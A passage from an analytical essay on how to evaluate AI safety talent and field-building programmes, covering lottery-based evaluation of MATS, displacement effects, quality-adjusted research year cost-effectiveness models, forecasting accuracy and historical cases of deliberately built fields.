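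The study provides little evidence about effects over decades. Its main comparisons extend five or six years after the course, and Ash and colleagues state that the design can't estimate long-term effects because the comparison judges eventually take the course themselves. They found that the use of economic language in written opinions rose at first, but they found no clear effect over the longer run.

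This study is useful for AI governance because it measures officials' decisions, which are closer to the final outcome than careers are. A course on AI for regulators could have similar effects, but judges have unusual freedom to act on a new idea, while a civil servant who changes her mind may still have to persuade a minister. The sentencing result is also a warning that people who teach officials a way of thinking don't control which decisions the officials apply it to. Criminal law wasn't a focus of the teaching, and Ash and colleagues thought that economics could have pushed sentences in either direction.

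### What one MATS round could detect

Besides its 120 offers, MATS put about 63 people on a waitlist in summer 2026. Suppose that half of the waitlisted people will work in AI safety anyway. With the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), the smallest difference that a comparison of the two groups can reliably detect is

2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/120 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.22

or about 22 percentage points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power.

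That is larger than most of the effects on jobs that the CeMENT and NIH studies found. If MATS raised the share by 15 points, one round would have only a 50% chance of producing a significant result. If the true effect were 10 points, a positive result would have to be about 15 points or more to be significant, so rounds that appeared to succeed would overstate the effect by at least half.

Pooling five rounds of the same size would reduce the detectable difference to about 10 points. At two rounds a year, recruitment would take two and a half years, plus however long it takes for careers to develop.

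The main problem with using the waitlist as a control group is that research groups ranked the applicants, and the people on the waitlist were the ones they liked less. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. Suppose MATS had no effect, but 60% of the people with offers and 45% of those on the waitlist were going to enter the field anyway. The comparison would show a 15-point effect. An evaluator would be unsure after one round whether MATS had helped, but after five the difference would be more than four standard errors from zero, and she would be wrongly confident that it had.

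A partial lottery would avoid selection bias and lose little precision. MATS could give 60 offers to its top choices, then draw lots for the other 60 among the remaining 123 people. It could then detect a difference of about 25 points with one round, or about 11 with five.

Repeat applications would weaken a lottery for MATS places. If 30% of the losers got in later, a 10-point effect of taking part would appear as a 7-point gap between winners and losers, and MATS would need about twice as many people to detect it. If losers joined other fellowships, the lottery would estimate what MATS adds to the alternatives, which is what a funder of MATS wants to know. A funder of the whole pipeline would learn much less, because a small effect could mean that all the fellowships work equally well or that none of them works.

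### When one applicant's job is another's loss

Even when a fellowship selects people by a perfect lottery, comparing them with those not selected can overstate its effect on the field. Suppose 100 people compete for 40 safety jobs. A fellowship takes 50 of them by lottery, and 25 of those fellows get jobs, which leaves 15 jobs for the other 50 people. The share with safety jobs is 50% among fellows and 30% among the others, an apparent effect of 20 percentage points, but the total number of people with jobs is still 40. Without the fellowship, each group would get about 20 jobs, so half of the gap is the fellows' gain and half is the others' loss. This is displacement, in which a participant takes a job that someone else would have had.

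In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested whether a job-placement service for young, educated job seekers in France harmed those who didn't get it. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would get help in each of 235 local labour markets, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and then randomly picked the individuals. If people without help do worse where many others get it than where nobody does, the programme is hurting them.

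After eight months, people picked for help were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains were temporary and seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible people who did not get help, particularly where jobs were scarce or most competing job seekers were educated. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. With an ordinary lottery, they would have measured the eight-month gain but missed the losses.

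Jobs in AI safety also attract many educated applicants, so displacement is a serious possibility. Its extent depends on whether the number of jobs rises with the number of good candidates. If 80,000 Hours is right that employers leave posts open because few applicants are good enough, a newly trained researcher may fill a post that would have stayed empty. Fellows can also create jobs, as Hobbhahn did by founding Apollo. But if an organisation has money for three researchers and already has ten suitable applicants, an eleventh applicant can change only who gets hired.

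Displacement rarely eliminates all the benefit, because employers presumably pick the better candidate. Suppose a fellowship causes 20 people to get safety jobs, and 15 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else who is 80% as good. The fellowship has added 5 full careers and 15 improvements worth a fifth of a career each, or 8 careers in all. The total is slightly higher if the displaced people find other useful work, and lower if they give up on the field.

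Tenured posts in top economics departments are limited too, so some of CeMENT's gains may have come from displacing other economists. That matters little if the aim is to have more women in those posts, but a lot if the aim is more total research. The NIH trainees probably displaced fewer people, because medical schools were growing fast.

Nobody could repeat the French design for AI safety jobs, because those jobs don't divide into 235 separate markets. Most technical researchers apply to the same few dozen organisations. A cheaper approach is for an evaluator to contact employers soon after they hire a fellow and ask who came second, whether they would have hired that person, and how much worse the work would have been. The evaluator could then look up the runners-up a year later, though the employers' answers would still be guesses.

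### Objections to lotteries

The most common worry is that a lottery will turn away an outstanding researcher, which matters more if a few fellows do most of the good. The loss depends on how well selectors can identify such people near the borderline. If each round of the MATS example had one such person among the 123, and the normal process would give that person a 60% chance of getting one of the 60 places, the lottery would lower the chance to 49%. MATS would then lose about one outstanding researcher every nine rounds. If the selectors' rankings within that group are no better than chance, it would lose none on average.

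There is some evidence that selectors overrate their judgement of close cases. Azoulay and colleagues cite a Houston medical school that had to admit 50 more students in 1979 after the state legislature intervened. The school had interviewed and rejected these students, yet they did about as well as their classmates in their studies and clinical work. MATS's applications also predict mentors' ratings poorly, though range restriction may explain this.

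Mentors object more specifically that they need to work closely with whoever gets the place. They could still choose under a lottery within pairs, in which each mentor names two people she would be equally happy to supervise and a coin toss decides between them. CeMENT similarly drew lots within groups of women who worked on related topics. A mentor with a clear favourite could say so and leave that place out of the experiment.

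When a programme has more good applicants than places, choosing among them by lottery doesn't reduce the number who get in. Some people still find it unfair to let chance decide something that affects a career, but close decisions at MATS already seem to depend a good deal on which mentor reads the application. CeMENT told everyone that it had too many applicants and had chosen at random, which is arguably kinder than letting people believe they weren't good enough. The fairness objection is much stronger when a programme has places to spare, because it would then be withholding help purely for research.

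Another answer to the fairness complaint is to give everyone a place eventually and draw lots for who goes first. As in the judges study, the comparison ends once the second group starts. Staggering places this way also delays some people by six months or more, which is a drawback if the main benefit of a fellowship is to get people working sooner.

Looking people up would cost little compared with running the programme. If it took three hours each at $60 an hour, looking up 123 people would cost about $22,000, while stipends and computing for 120 MATS fellows come to about $3.2 million a round, before staff and offices. Time is a bigger constraint, because a programme that starts a lottery now won't have five rounds of one-year results until about 2030. Several fellowships could collect that many results sooner by running lotteries in the same year and agreeing beforehand on what counts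 as a safety job.

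## Cost-effectiveness models and forecasts

A funder can use a comparison group to find out how many careers a fellowship changed. To choose between that fellowship and a prize or a workshop, she also needs a common unit for their effects and the full cost of each. Most programmes don't publish even the full cost. Of the 17 that Thomas-Walters audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, only one gives a fully loaded cost per outcome.

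The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building charity, made the most explicit public attempt at a common unit when it commissioned models of several programmes in 2023. The modellers released their code and added one factor at a time, so outsiders can see roughly which guesses produce which results.

### How a quality-adjusted research year works

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one quality-adjusted research year (QARY) as 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community. She is at her peak productivity, does the work now, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. The modellers convert everyone else's work into this unit. For one participant, over 60 years from the start of the programme, the formula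 is

QARYs = *e* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *s*(*t*) d*t*

- *e* is scientist-equivalence. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. For a student, *e* is an average over the jobs she might get.
- *a* is research ability, where 1 is the community's average.
- *h* is the share of a full working year that she spends on research.
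- *r* is the relevance of her topic. Adversarial robustness is 1, work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) is 10, and topics that the Center thinks have little to do with safety are 0.
- *q* is her productivity compared with her peak.
- *d* is the discount for later work, normally 0.8^*t*.
- *s* is the chance that she is still in AI.

A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

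The modellers begin with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from two years after the start until year 60. With the programme they study adversarial robustness, and without it they study something irrelevant. Leaving out the other adjustments, the benefit is

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs

or 58 per $1 million.

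Adding only the usual discount of 20% a year reduces the 58 years of work to the integral of 0.8^*t* from year 2 to year 60, which is about 2.9 years. The programme then produces 0.57 QARYs, or 2.9 per $1 million. The example also assumes that none of the students would have chosen a relevant topic without the programme. If half of them would have, both results halve.

### Results for real programmes

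The Center's models cover four programmes for students and three for professionals. They also include two ways of funding research directly, as a benchmark.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (10 days and a scholarship, for secondary-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (a summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
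| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Benchmark: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Benchmark: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

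The social is estimated to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, mostly because Atlas costs 1,700 times as much. The social's estimated benefit is only 3.5 times as large. A party clearly costs less than a fellowship with scholarships, so the doubtful figure is the social's estimated benefit of 150 QARYs.

It can be roughly reconstructed. The code implies an average of about 312 attendees. Because many are professors, each counts as about 2.3 scientists. The event raises the average relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.257, and a career with the usual discounts is worth about four years of present work:

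312 × 2.3 × 0.051 × 4 ≈ 146

That is nearly half a QARY per person, and the Center counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The rise of 0.051 came from asking people who knew the programmes what participants had worked on before and afterwards, and weighting the answers by the Center's view of each topic. The modellers concede that this isn't a robust way to estimate such an important number, and recommend comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

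The social could still be good value. Even if it changed people's research only 1/170 as much as the Center assumed, it would be as cost-effective as the benchmark of paying a scientist. But the estimate doesn't rule out that the social has no effect on research. A funder with $9 million also couldn't pay for 1,700 such events, because NeurIPS takes place once a year. The modellers say that socials scale much less well than prizes and workshops, and they don't advise dropping every programme with a lower score.

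The estimate of 4.7 for Atlas may also be too low, because Atlas taught rationality as well as AI safety and the models count only technical safety research. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure.

### The guesses behind the ranking

For the student programmes, the modellers show how the estimates change as they add factors. All figures are QARYs per $1 million.

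| Factors included so far | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance and type of research job | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, discounting | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The last step divides the stipends' score by more than 50 but the student group's score by only 20, because the group includes PhD students who will soon do research.

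Relevance is the most contentious input, and the modellers say two plausible views of it could change a programme's benefit a thousandfold. In one hypothetical example, they cut $15,000 from the Trojan Detection Challenge's awards and changed its topic to "power aversion", research on keeping AI systems from seeking power. The Center rates the new topic's relevance at 100, compared with 10 for the original, and the prize's score rose from 390 to 9,900. Someone who considers the two topics equally relevant would count only the savings as an improvement.

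The weights given to different jobs are also debatable. One professor counts as much as 100 engineers, which may suit a university department but seems odd for a company where engineers build the tests that researchers rely on.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs* also reports that its results are "surprisingly stable" under changes to less contentious inputs, but the changes were fairly small. For instance, the modellers raised and lowered the chances of getting a research job by a factor of about 1.3. Judging by BlueDot's evidence on its alumni, it could have caused 20 careers or several times as many, so testing a factor of five would have been more informative.

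One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked which inputs were the Center's own views and which came from data such as feedback surveys, and whether the Center had changed its spending as a result. Another couldn't find the ability weights. The modellers describe average abilities in the student group ranging from 0.9 for MLSS to 1.5 for PhD students, and a benchmark scientist with an ability of 10, but the reader found every ability variable in the parameter files set to one. The discussion ends with the question of where the 10 is stored.

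This hardly affects the ranking of student programmes, whose ability weights are all close to one, but it does affect the comparison with direct work. With an ability of 10, the benchmark scientist yields 170 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 140 for the student group. With an ability of 1, she would yield 17, about an eighth of the group's figure. Whether field-building beats research in this model therefore depends heavily on the ability of the researcher the funder could otherwise have hired, which was also the weak point of the multiplier argument.

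The modellers call their assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone" and say that most are second-hand guesses that people made after brief thought. They also warn that the models ignore threshold effects and interactions between programmes.

### Research now or research later

The research discount rate is the yearly rate at which later research loses value compared with research done now. The Center's models use 20%. The argument is that new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher influences everyone who follows. The modellers suggest that interpretability might have 20% more researchers today if it had started a year sooner. They find even 30% plausible, and say the rate would rise further if transformative AI arrived early or if AI systems could do much of the research themselves.

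Others think the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced models and better concepts, so for them the rate could be negative. The gap between the two views is large for students, who might finish a PhD in about eight years. The table shows what a research year at that point is worth, and compares an invented workshop that adds one research year now with an invented student course that adds three eight years from now.

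| Yearly change in value | Research years in 8 years' time that equal one now | Value of the course, if the workshop is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% | 17 | 0.17 |
| Falls 20% | 6 | 0.50 |
| Falls 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| No change | 1 | 3 |
| Rises 20% | 0.23 | 13 |

The course is more cost-effective whenever the rate is below about 13%. Two funders who agree on everything the programmes did can still reach estimates for the course that differ by a factor of 26, if one uses the Center's rate and the other thinks research gains 20% in value each year.

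In the Center's results, the three professional programmes rank in the same order at every rate because they all affect research straight away. Among student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones.

A constant discount rate is also an awkward way to express a belief that the decisive events will come soon. At 20% a year, about a third of the value of a long stream of research still lies more than five years away. Someone who thinks only the next five years count should give zero weight to everything after that, which rules out the course completely. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of this should calculate the value in both cases and average the results. A single rate can't represent both a deadline and an early researcher's influence on a young topic.

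### Why the Center stopped at research years

The modellers chose to measure programmes in QARYs. They had considered measuring reductions in existential risk, in hundredths of a percentage point, which would have let them compare a student group with almost any other project. But that would have required strong assumptions about how research improves safety. Data can inform the parts of a QARY, such as how many people a programme reaches and what they go on to study, and a programme's staff can influence those parts and see the results sooner.

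Stopping here is reasonable, since it separates what someone could measure from what nobody can. But the relevance ratings reintroduce part of the missing link, because rating trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness is a claim about which research lowers risk more.

Stopping at research also excludes work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. A fellowship that placed every participant in a government AI institute would score zero unless they did technical research there. The modellers suggest fixing an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. For example, a funder might decide that a year of a good policy adviser's work is worth two QARYs and apply that rate to all her grants. This would make her consistent, but she would have no more evidence for the figure of two than the Center has for its figures of 10 and 100.

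### Later attempts

No later model seems to cover as many kinds of programme. Two narrower ones show what happens when an evaluator chooses a simpler unit.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that the camp turns 5 to 10% of participants into new researchers, at a headline cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, so the full range is $6,000 (the low budget and the high rate) to $60,000 (the high budget and the low rate). Arb's narrower range pairs the low budget with the low rate and the high budget with the high rate.

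Arb Research compares this with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals, and finds that a year of "upskilling" costs $53,000 and a year of an existing researcher's time about $80,000. The camp's headline price is lower than both, but a new researcher also needs a salary. Arb points out that if a university or company pays it, the funder gets the research for free. If the same funder pays $80,000 a year for ten years, the total is about $830,000 even at the upper headline price, and recruitment is less than 4% of it. The camp's value then depends mostly on whether this researcher is better than the next person the funder could have supported.

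Converting the price into QARYs reintroduces the earlier disagreements. At the Center's discount rate, an average scientist who starts work on adversarial robustness today produces at most 4.5 QARYs over her career. At $30,000 per scientist, that is at most 150 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 1,500 if she studies trojans instead.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to start a "GiveWell for AI safety" with videos, because viewing figures are easy to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

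minutes watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message ÷ cost

Fidelity is measured relative to an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, and alignment runs from −1 to 1 depending on how much the evaluator agrees with the message. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

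One creator replied that the estimated viewing time for his short videos was too low by an order of magnitude and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. With his numbers, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, and thought it should be $26,000, because he had counted unpaid time for every creator. If the creator is right about viewing time and Abramovitch is right about cost, the score is about 120. The creator also disputed the quality weights, and checking his accounts can't settle that disagreement.

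This is a good argument for publishing such models, since the person best placed to spot an error saw it within days. Counting unpaid time is also sensible, because Arb's price per researcher includes only the organisers' budget. A camp that relied more on volunteer mentors would appear to get cheaper even if it took just as much of people's time.

A reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, endorsed the three quality factors but objected that viewer-minutes are the wrong proxy if the aim is for people to act. A ten-minute video that leads one viewer to apply for a fellowship may do more than an hour-long video that entertains a thousand people. Chen and Abramovitch eventually want to compare videos with fellowships, research and lobbying. They will need a measure much closer to a QARY for that, and it will raise the same arguments about relevance.

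### Asking experts about the last link

A funder who wants to estimate how research years affect risk could ask experts how much difference more research would make. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked a similar question in a 2021 survey of 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 20%.

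That estimate covers everything at stake in the research, but a funder needs to know the effect of one more year of it. If "enough" means another 100,000 research years, and each contributes equally, one year reduces the danger by 2 in a million. This is close to the forum contributor's figure of 1.7 in a million for a year of work by a MATS fellow. If "enough" means 10,000 years, the reduction is 20 in a million. The survey provides no basis for choosing between these two totals, and its respondents work on the problem they were rating.

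A better question would ask experts for the risk in two futures that differ only in the size of the field, such as one where funders double the number of safety researchers within three years and one where they don't. The change has to be large, because people can't easily judge the difference between a 10% risk and a 9.999% risk. The wording also has to make clear why the field grew. Experts asked only to imagine a world with twice as many researchers may picture one that has had a frightening accident, and give a higher risk for that reason.

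Even careful forecasters give very different estimates of AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) debated for months. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The debates barely changed either group's estimates. If both groups believed that a programme removed one thousandth of the risk, the superforecasters would estimate that it lowered the probability of extinction by about 4 in a million, and the experts by 30 in a million.

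### How accurate long-range forecasts are

One could try to settle such disputes by trusting whoever has forecast well before. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2025 by scoring the tournament's questions that had come due, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems did so in July 2025.

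Forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relation to how much existential risk they predicted, so a funder can't use the scores to choose between the sceptics' and the worriers' estimates of extinction risk. The underestimates of AI progress suggest that she should distrust any argument that relies on slow progress, but forecasting a test result is a different skill from forecasting whether researchers will prevent a disaster.

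There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts over decades are. For *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead and later checked. Most of those he found were too vague to score, came without probabilities, or gave no indication of how hard the questions had been. Difficulty matters because being right 80% of the time can be a poor result if the questions were easy. Muehlhauser concluded that past exercises provide very little evidence either way on whether long-range forecasting works.

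The best later study is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Philip Tetlock and three co-authors. They scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage in predicting which national borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster for border predictions than for nuclear ones as the forecasts reached further ahead.

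So expertise can improve forecasts over 25 years, at least on some subjects. The researchers had chosen things that change slowly and rarely, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. A specialist on nuclear proliferation in 1988 also had four decades of cases to learn from. There are no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and AI changes quickly. The nuclear result is therefore the more hopeful of the two precedents, but the other is probably more similar to forecasting AI catastrophe.

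### How well funders predict their own grants

Grantmakers do have a track record on shorter-term questions. Open Philanthropy's staff often attach probabilities to what a grant will achieve, such as a 70% chance that a grantee reaches some milestone within a year. Javier Prieto analysed these predictions in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* in 2022. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them. They were fairly well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. However, they were overconfident when they gave probabilities of 90% or more.

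The staff's Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Forecasters can be well calibrated without much insight into particular grants. If half of all milestones are met, a grantmaker who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, even though those forecasts don't distinguish good grants from bad ones.

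Prieto warns that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and that the scored predictions weren't a random sample. Only 13% of all the predictions had a horizon of four years or more. He found no clear drop in accuracy at longer horizons, though staff may have chosen easier questions for those.

Predictions about people are harder to check. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later revisited his ratings. The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37, so he had overrated some researchers and underrated others. He had first rated the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average". If a few people do most of the good, these two errors would matter most to a funder.

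One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit wished that Coefficient Giving would publish its internal estimates for grants of more than $10 million. The estimates would be even more useful if the foundation published them when it made each grant and included probabilities for early results, such as how many fellows will be in safety jobs after two years and how many of those jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. Someone outside the foundation could then score the forecasts.

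## Case histories of fields built on purpose and of policy influence

Nobody yet knows how AI safety will turn out, but funders built up other fields decades ago, and historians have written about the results. Muehlhauser (2017) examined several of these fields for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*.

He took candidates from existing collections of philanthropic history, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He chose among them mainly by how much a case resembled AI safety as it looked in mid-2016 and whether there were good sources on it. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories but investigated only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and he warns that his impressions of the other cases are more likely to be mistaken. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

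His main finding is that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these often work. The obvious ways are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres for an academic field, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for an advocacy movement. He also found that fields differ hugely in who funds them and in how much of their growth comes from outside events.

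### Bioethics and the authority that doctors left unclaimed

American doctors were long the presumed authorities on medical ethics, but from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret the profession's standards for himself. In the 1960s heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that required more than each doctor's own interpretation. Most of the profession regarded these questions as a distraction from medicine, while theologians and philosophers began to work on them full time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these "bioethicists" were the ones who had studied the questions.

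Philanthropists funded much of the development of bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and founded the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

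In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. They mostly taught the subject in the bioethicists' terms, because doctors hadn't written an ethics textbook, having never had a market for one.

Muehlhauser estimates that the funders spent a total of $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he says it's hard to know for sure.

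Some evidence on why the money had such a large effect comes from Europe. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that Europe had the same new technologies, but its medical associations never gave up their authority over ethics. The Dutch association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. If Baker is right, the same centres would probably have had much less influence in the Netherlands.

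For AI, it therefore matters who already claims authority over safety. By Parmy Olson's count, AI companies employ several hundred people to work on it. The companies' position looks more like that of European doctors than American ones, although governments may trust companies less than they trust doctors.

A field can also gain influence without doing good. The early bioethicists were more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques, and Muehlhauser notes that people still debate whether their rise was a good thing.

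### Cryonics, nanotechnology and hostile neighbours

Two of the fields Muehlhauser studied, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, barely grew. Cryonics companies preserve people at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. By the time of his study, they had preserved only about 250 people in half a century. Eric Drexler and a few others had promoted molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology in which tiny machines would build objects atom by atom, since the mid-1980s, but it had not attracted much money or scientific attention.

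Muehlhauser suggests that both fields made enemies in the same way:

1. Advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work.
2. They were dismissive of the nearest established science, which was cryobiology in one case and chemistry in the other.
3. Scientists in those fields resented the attention that unproven ideas were getting, and some wrongly suspected that money had followed it.
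4. They then worked to keep the newcomers out.

According to one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to block new members who practised cryonics, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Muehlhauser notes that the account may be biased. Similarly, the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

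Muehlhauser also gives a simpler explanation, that reviving frozen people and building objects atom by atom may not be feasible. Both explanations predict slow growth, so observing it doesn't favor either one. A more informative comparison would be a field with equally doubtful claims whose advocates stayed quiet and polite. If that field grew no faster, the publicity probably wasn't to blame.

His other cases show that early publicity isn't always harmful. *Reader's Digest* published an abridged version of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in 1945, when the free-market movement was still small, and more than half of about 40 leaders in animal welfare named Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* as an early influence. But a popular movement can grow by recruiting the public, whereas cryonics needed cryobiologists and technical AI safety needs machine-learning researchers. How AI safety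 advocates talk about other people's work may therefore matter more than how early they seek attention.

### Conservative funders who changed their minds

Muehlhauser's account of the conservative legal movement relies mainly on Steven Teles's book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which he thought might be the most impressive history he read for the project. By the 1970s liberals had a strong network of law schools, legal charities and government lawyers. Conservative donors responded by funding their own law firms, organised by region. The regional structure tied the firms to local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles whenever state intervention would help their companies. The firms were also mostly reactive, able to slow liberal causes but with little agenda of their own.

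In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised nearly all of this work. He wanted conservative lawyers to specialise by issue, move close to Washington, depend less on business and compete for students at universities. He also wanted them to stop pursuing results that were easy to measure but achieved little, such as amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court). Many conservative foundations accepted the criticism, and by the 1990s they had moved money from the work he attacked to organisations closer to his model.

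One beneficiary was the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had founded in the early 1980s to hold debates and conferences. Two newer law firms, the Center for Individual Rights and the Institute for Justice, took several important cases to the Supreme Court. According to Teles, none of the older firms came close to their record, despite the millions donors had spent on them.

The economic analysis of law had begun to succeed earlier, thanks largely to one organiser, Henry Manne. He ran seminars for law professors and judges, and a fellowship that put economics students through law school. Of its 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended his seminars, whose effects on rulings Ash and colleagues measured. The Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at elite law schools, and other schools followed. Olin and other conservative foundations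 spent at least $4.45 million on the subject between 1985 and 1989.

Teles reports that these funders made many bets and learned from the results, but judged them mostly by their own knowledge of the people involved rather than by narrow measures, which counts against relying on headcounts. He also warns against confusing a programme's aims with its by-products. Manne's seminars built a valuable network, but judges went because the discussions were stimulating. On this view, a funder who paid for networking itself might have got less of it.

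Still, the conservatives had feedback that AI safety funders lack. They could see which firms won cases and which professors got hired, and use those results to correct their personal judgement. The effect of their change of strategy is also hard to isolate, because Republican presidents appointed many federal judges between the first generation of law firms and the second. The newer firms may have won more partly because they argued before friendlier courts.

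### Histories that nobody wrote

Choosing cases with good sources makes success look more common than it is, because a field that failed early seldom gets a history. The bias can be large. Suppose funders tried the obvious methods in 100 young fields, and 20 became established. If historians wrote about 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, there would be books on 18 successes and 4 failures. A researcher who read them all would see a success rate of 82%, when the real one was 20%. And if 20% of similar fields without such funding also became established, the methods would have achieved nothing. (All of these numbers are invented.)

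Even cryonics and molecular nanotechnology lasted long enough for people to write books about them, so using them as cases introduces some survivorship bias. Open Philanthropy's other historical research has a similar bias. Coefficient Giving says it commissioned historians to analyse "major philanthropic success stories", and Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists studies of the Affordable Care Act, marriage equality and the fall in the price of HIV drugs. Studying such cases is a sensible way to learn what great success looks like, but it doesn't show how often funders achieve it.

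Outside events also make these cases hard to interpret. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for the rise of neoliberalism, the free-market movement that Hayek helped to lead, may be that its policies suited large companies and rich people, who then paid to spread them. The movement also got an opportunity that donors had not created when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

American environmentalism grew with less direction from large funders. The share of people who told Gallup that air and water pollution deserved more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Foundations gave seed money to most of the new organisations, but had little to do with most of the 12,000 or so local events on the first Earth Day. A senator wrote the movement's most useful law, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and the main environmental groups had almost no role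 in passing it. They noticed only later that its vague wording let them sue agencies that failed to study the environmental effects of their projects.

Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, is a more ordinary case. The John A. Hartford Foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million to build the field in the United States. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. But geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the foundation arrived, and a large generation of Americans was getting older. His main sources were a conversation about the foundation's funding and the foundation's own annual report.

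The cases show that deliberate field-building can work, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does.

### What a base rate would require

A base rate is the share of attempts that succeed. To estimate one for field-building, researchers would need to:

- list attempts from the time they began, for example from foundations' old grant records, so that forgotten failures are included
- define success before looking at the results
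- follow every case for the same period, such as 20 years
- find similar young fields that had no such support, and apply the same definition to them

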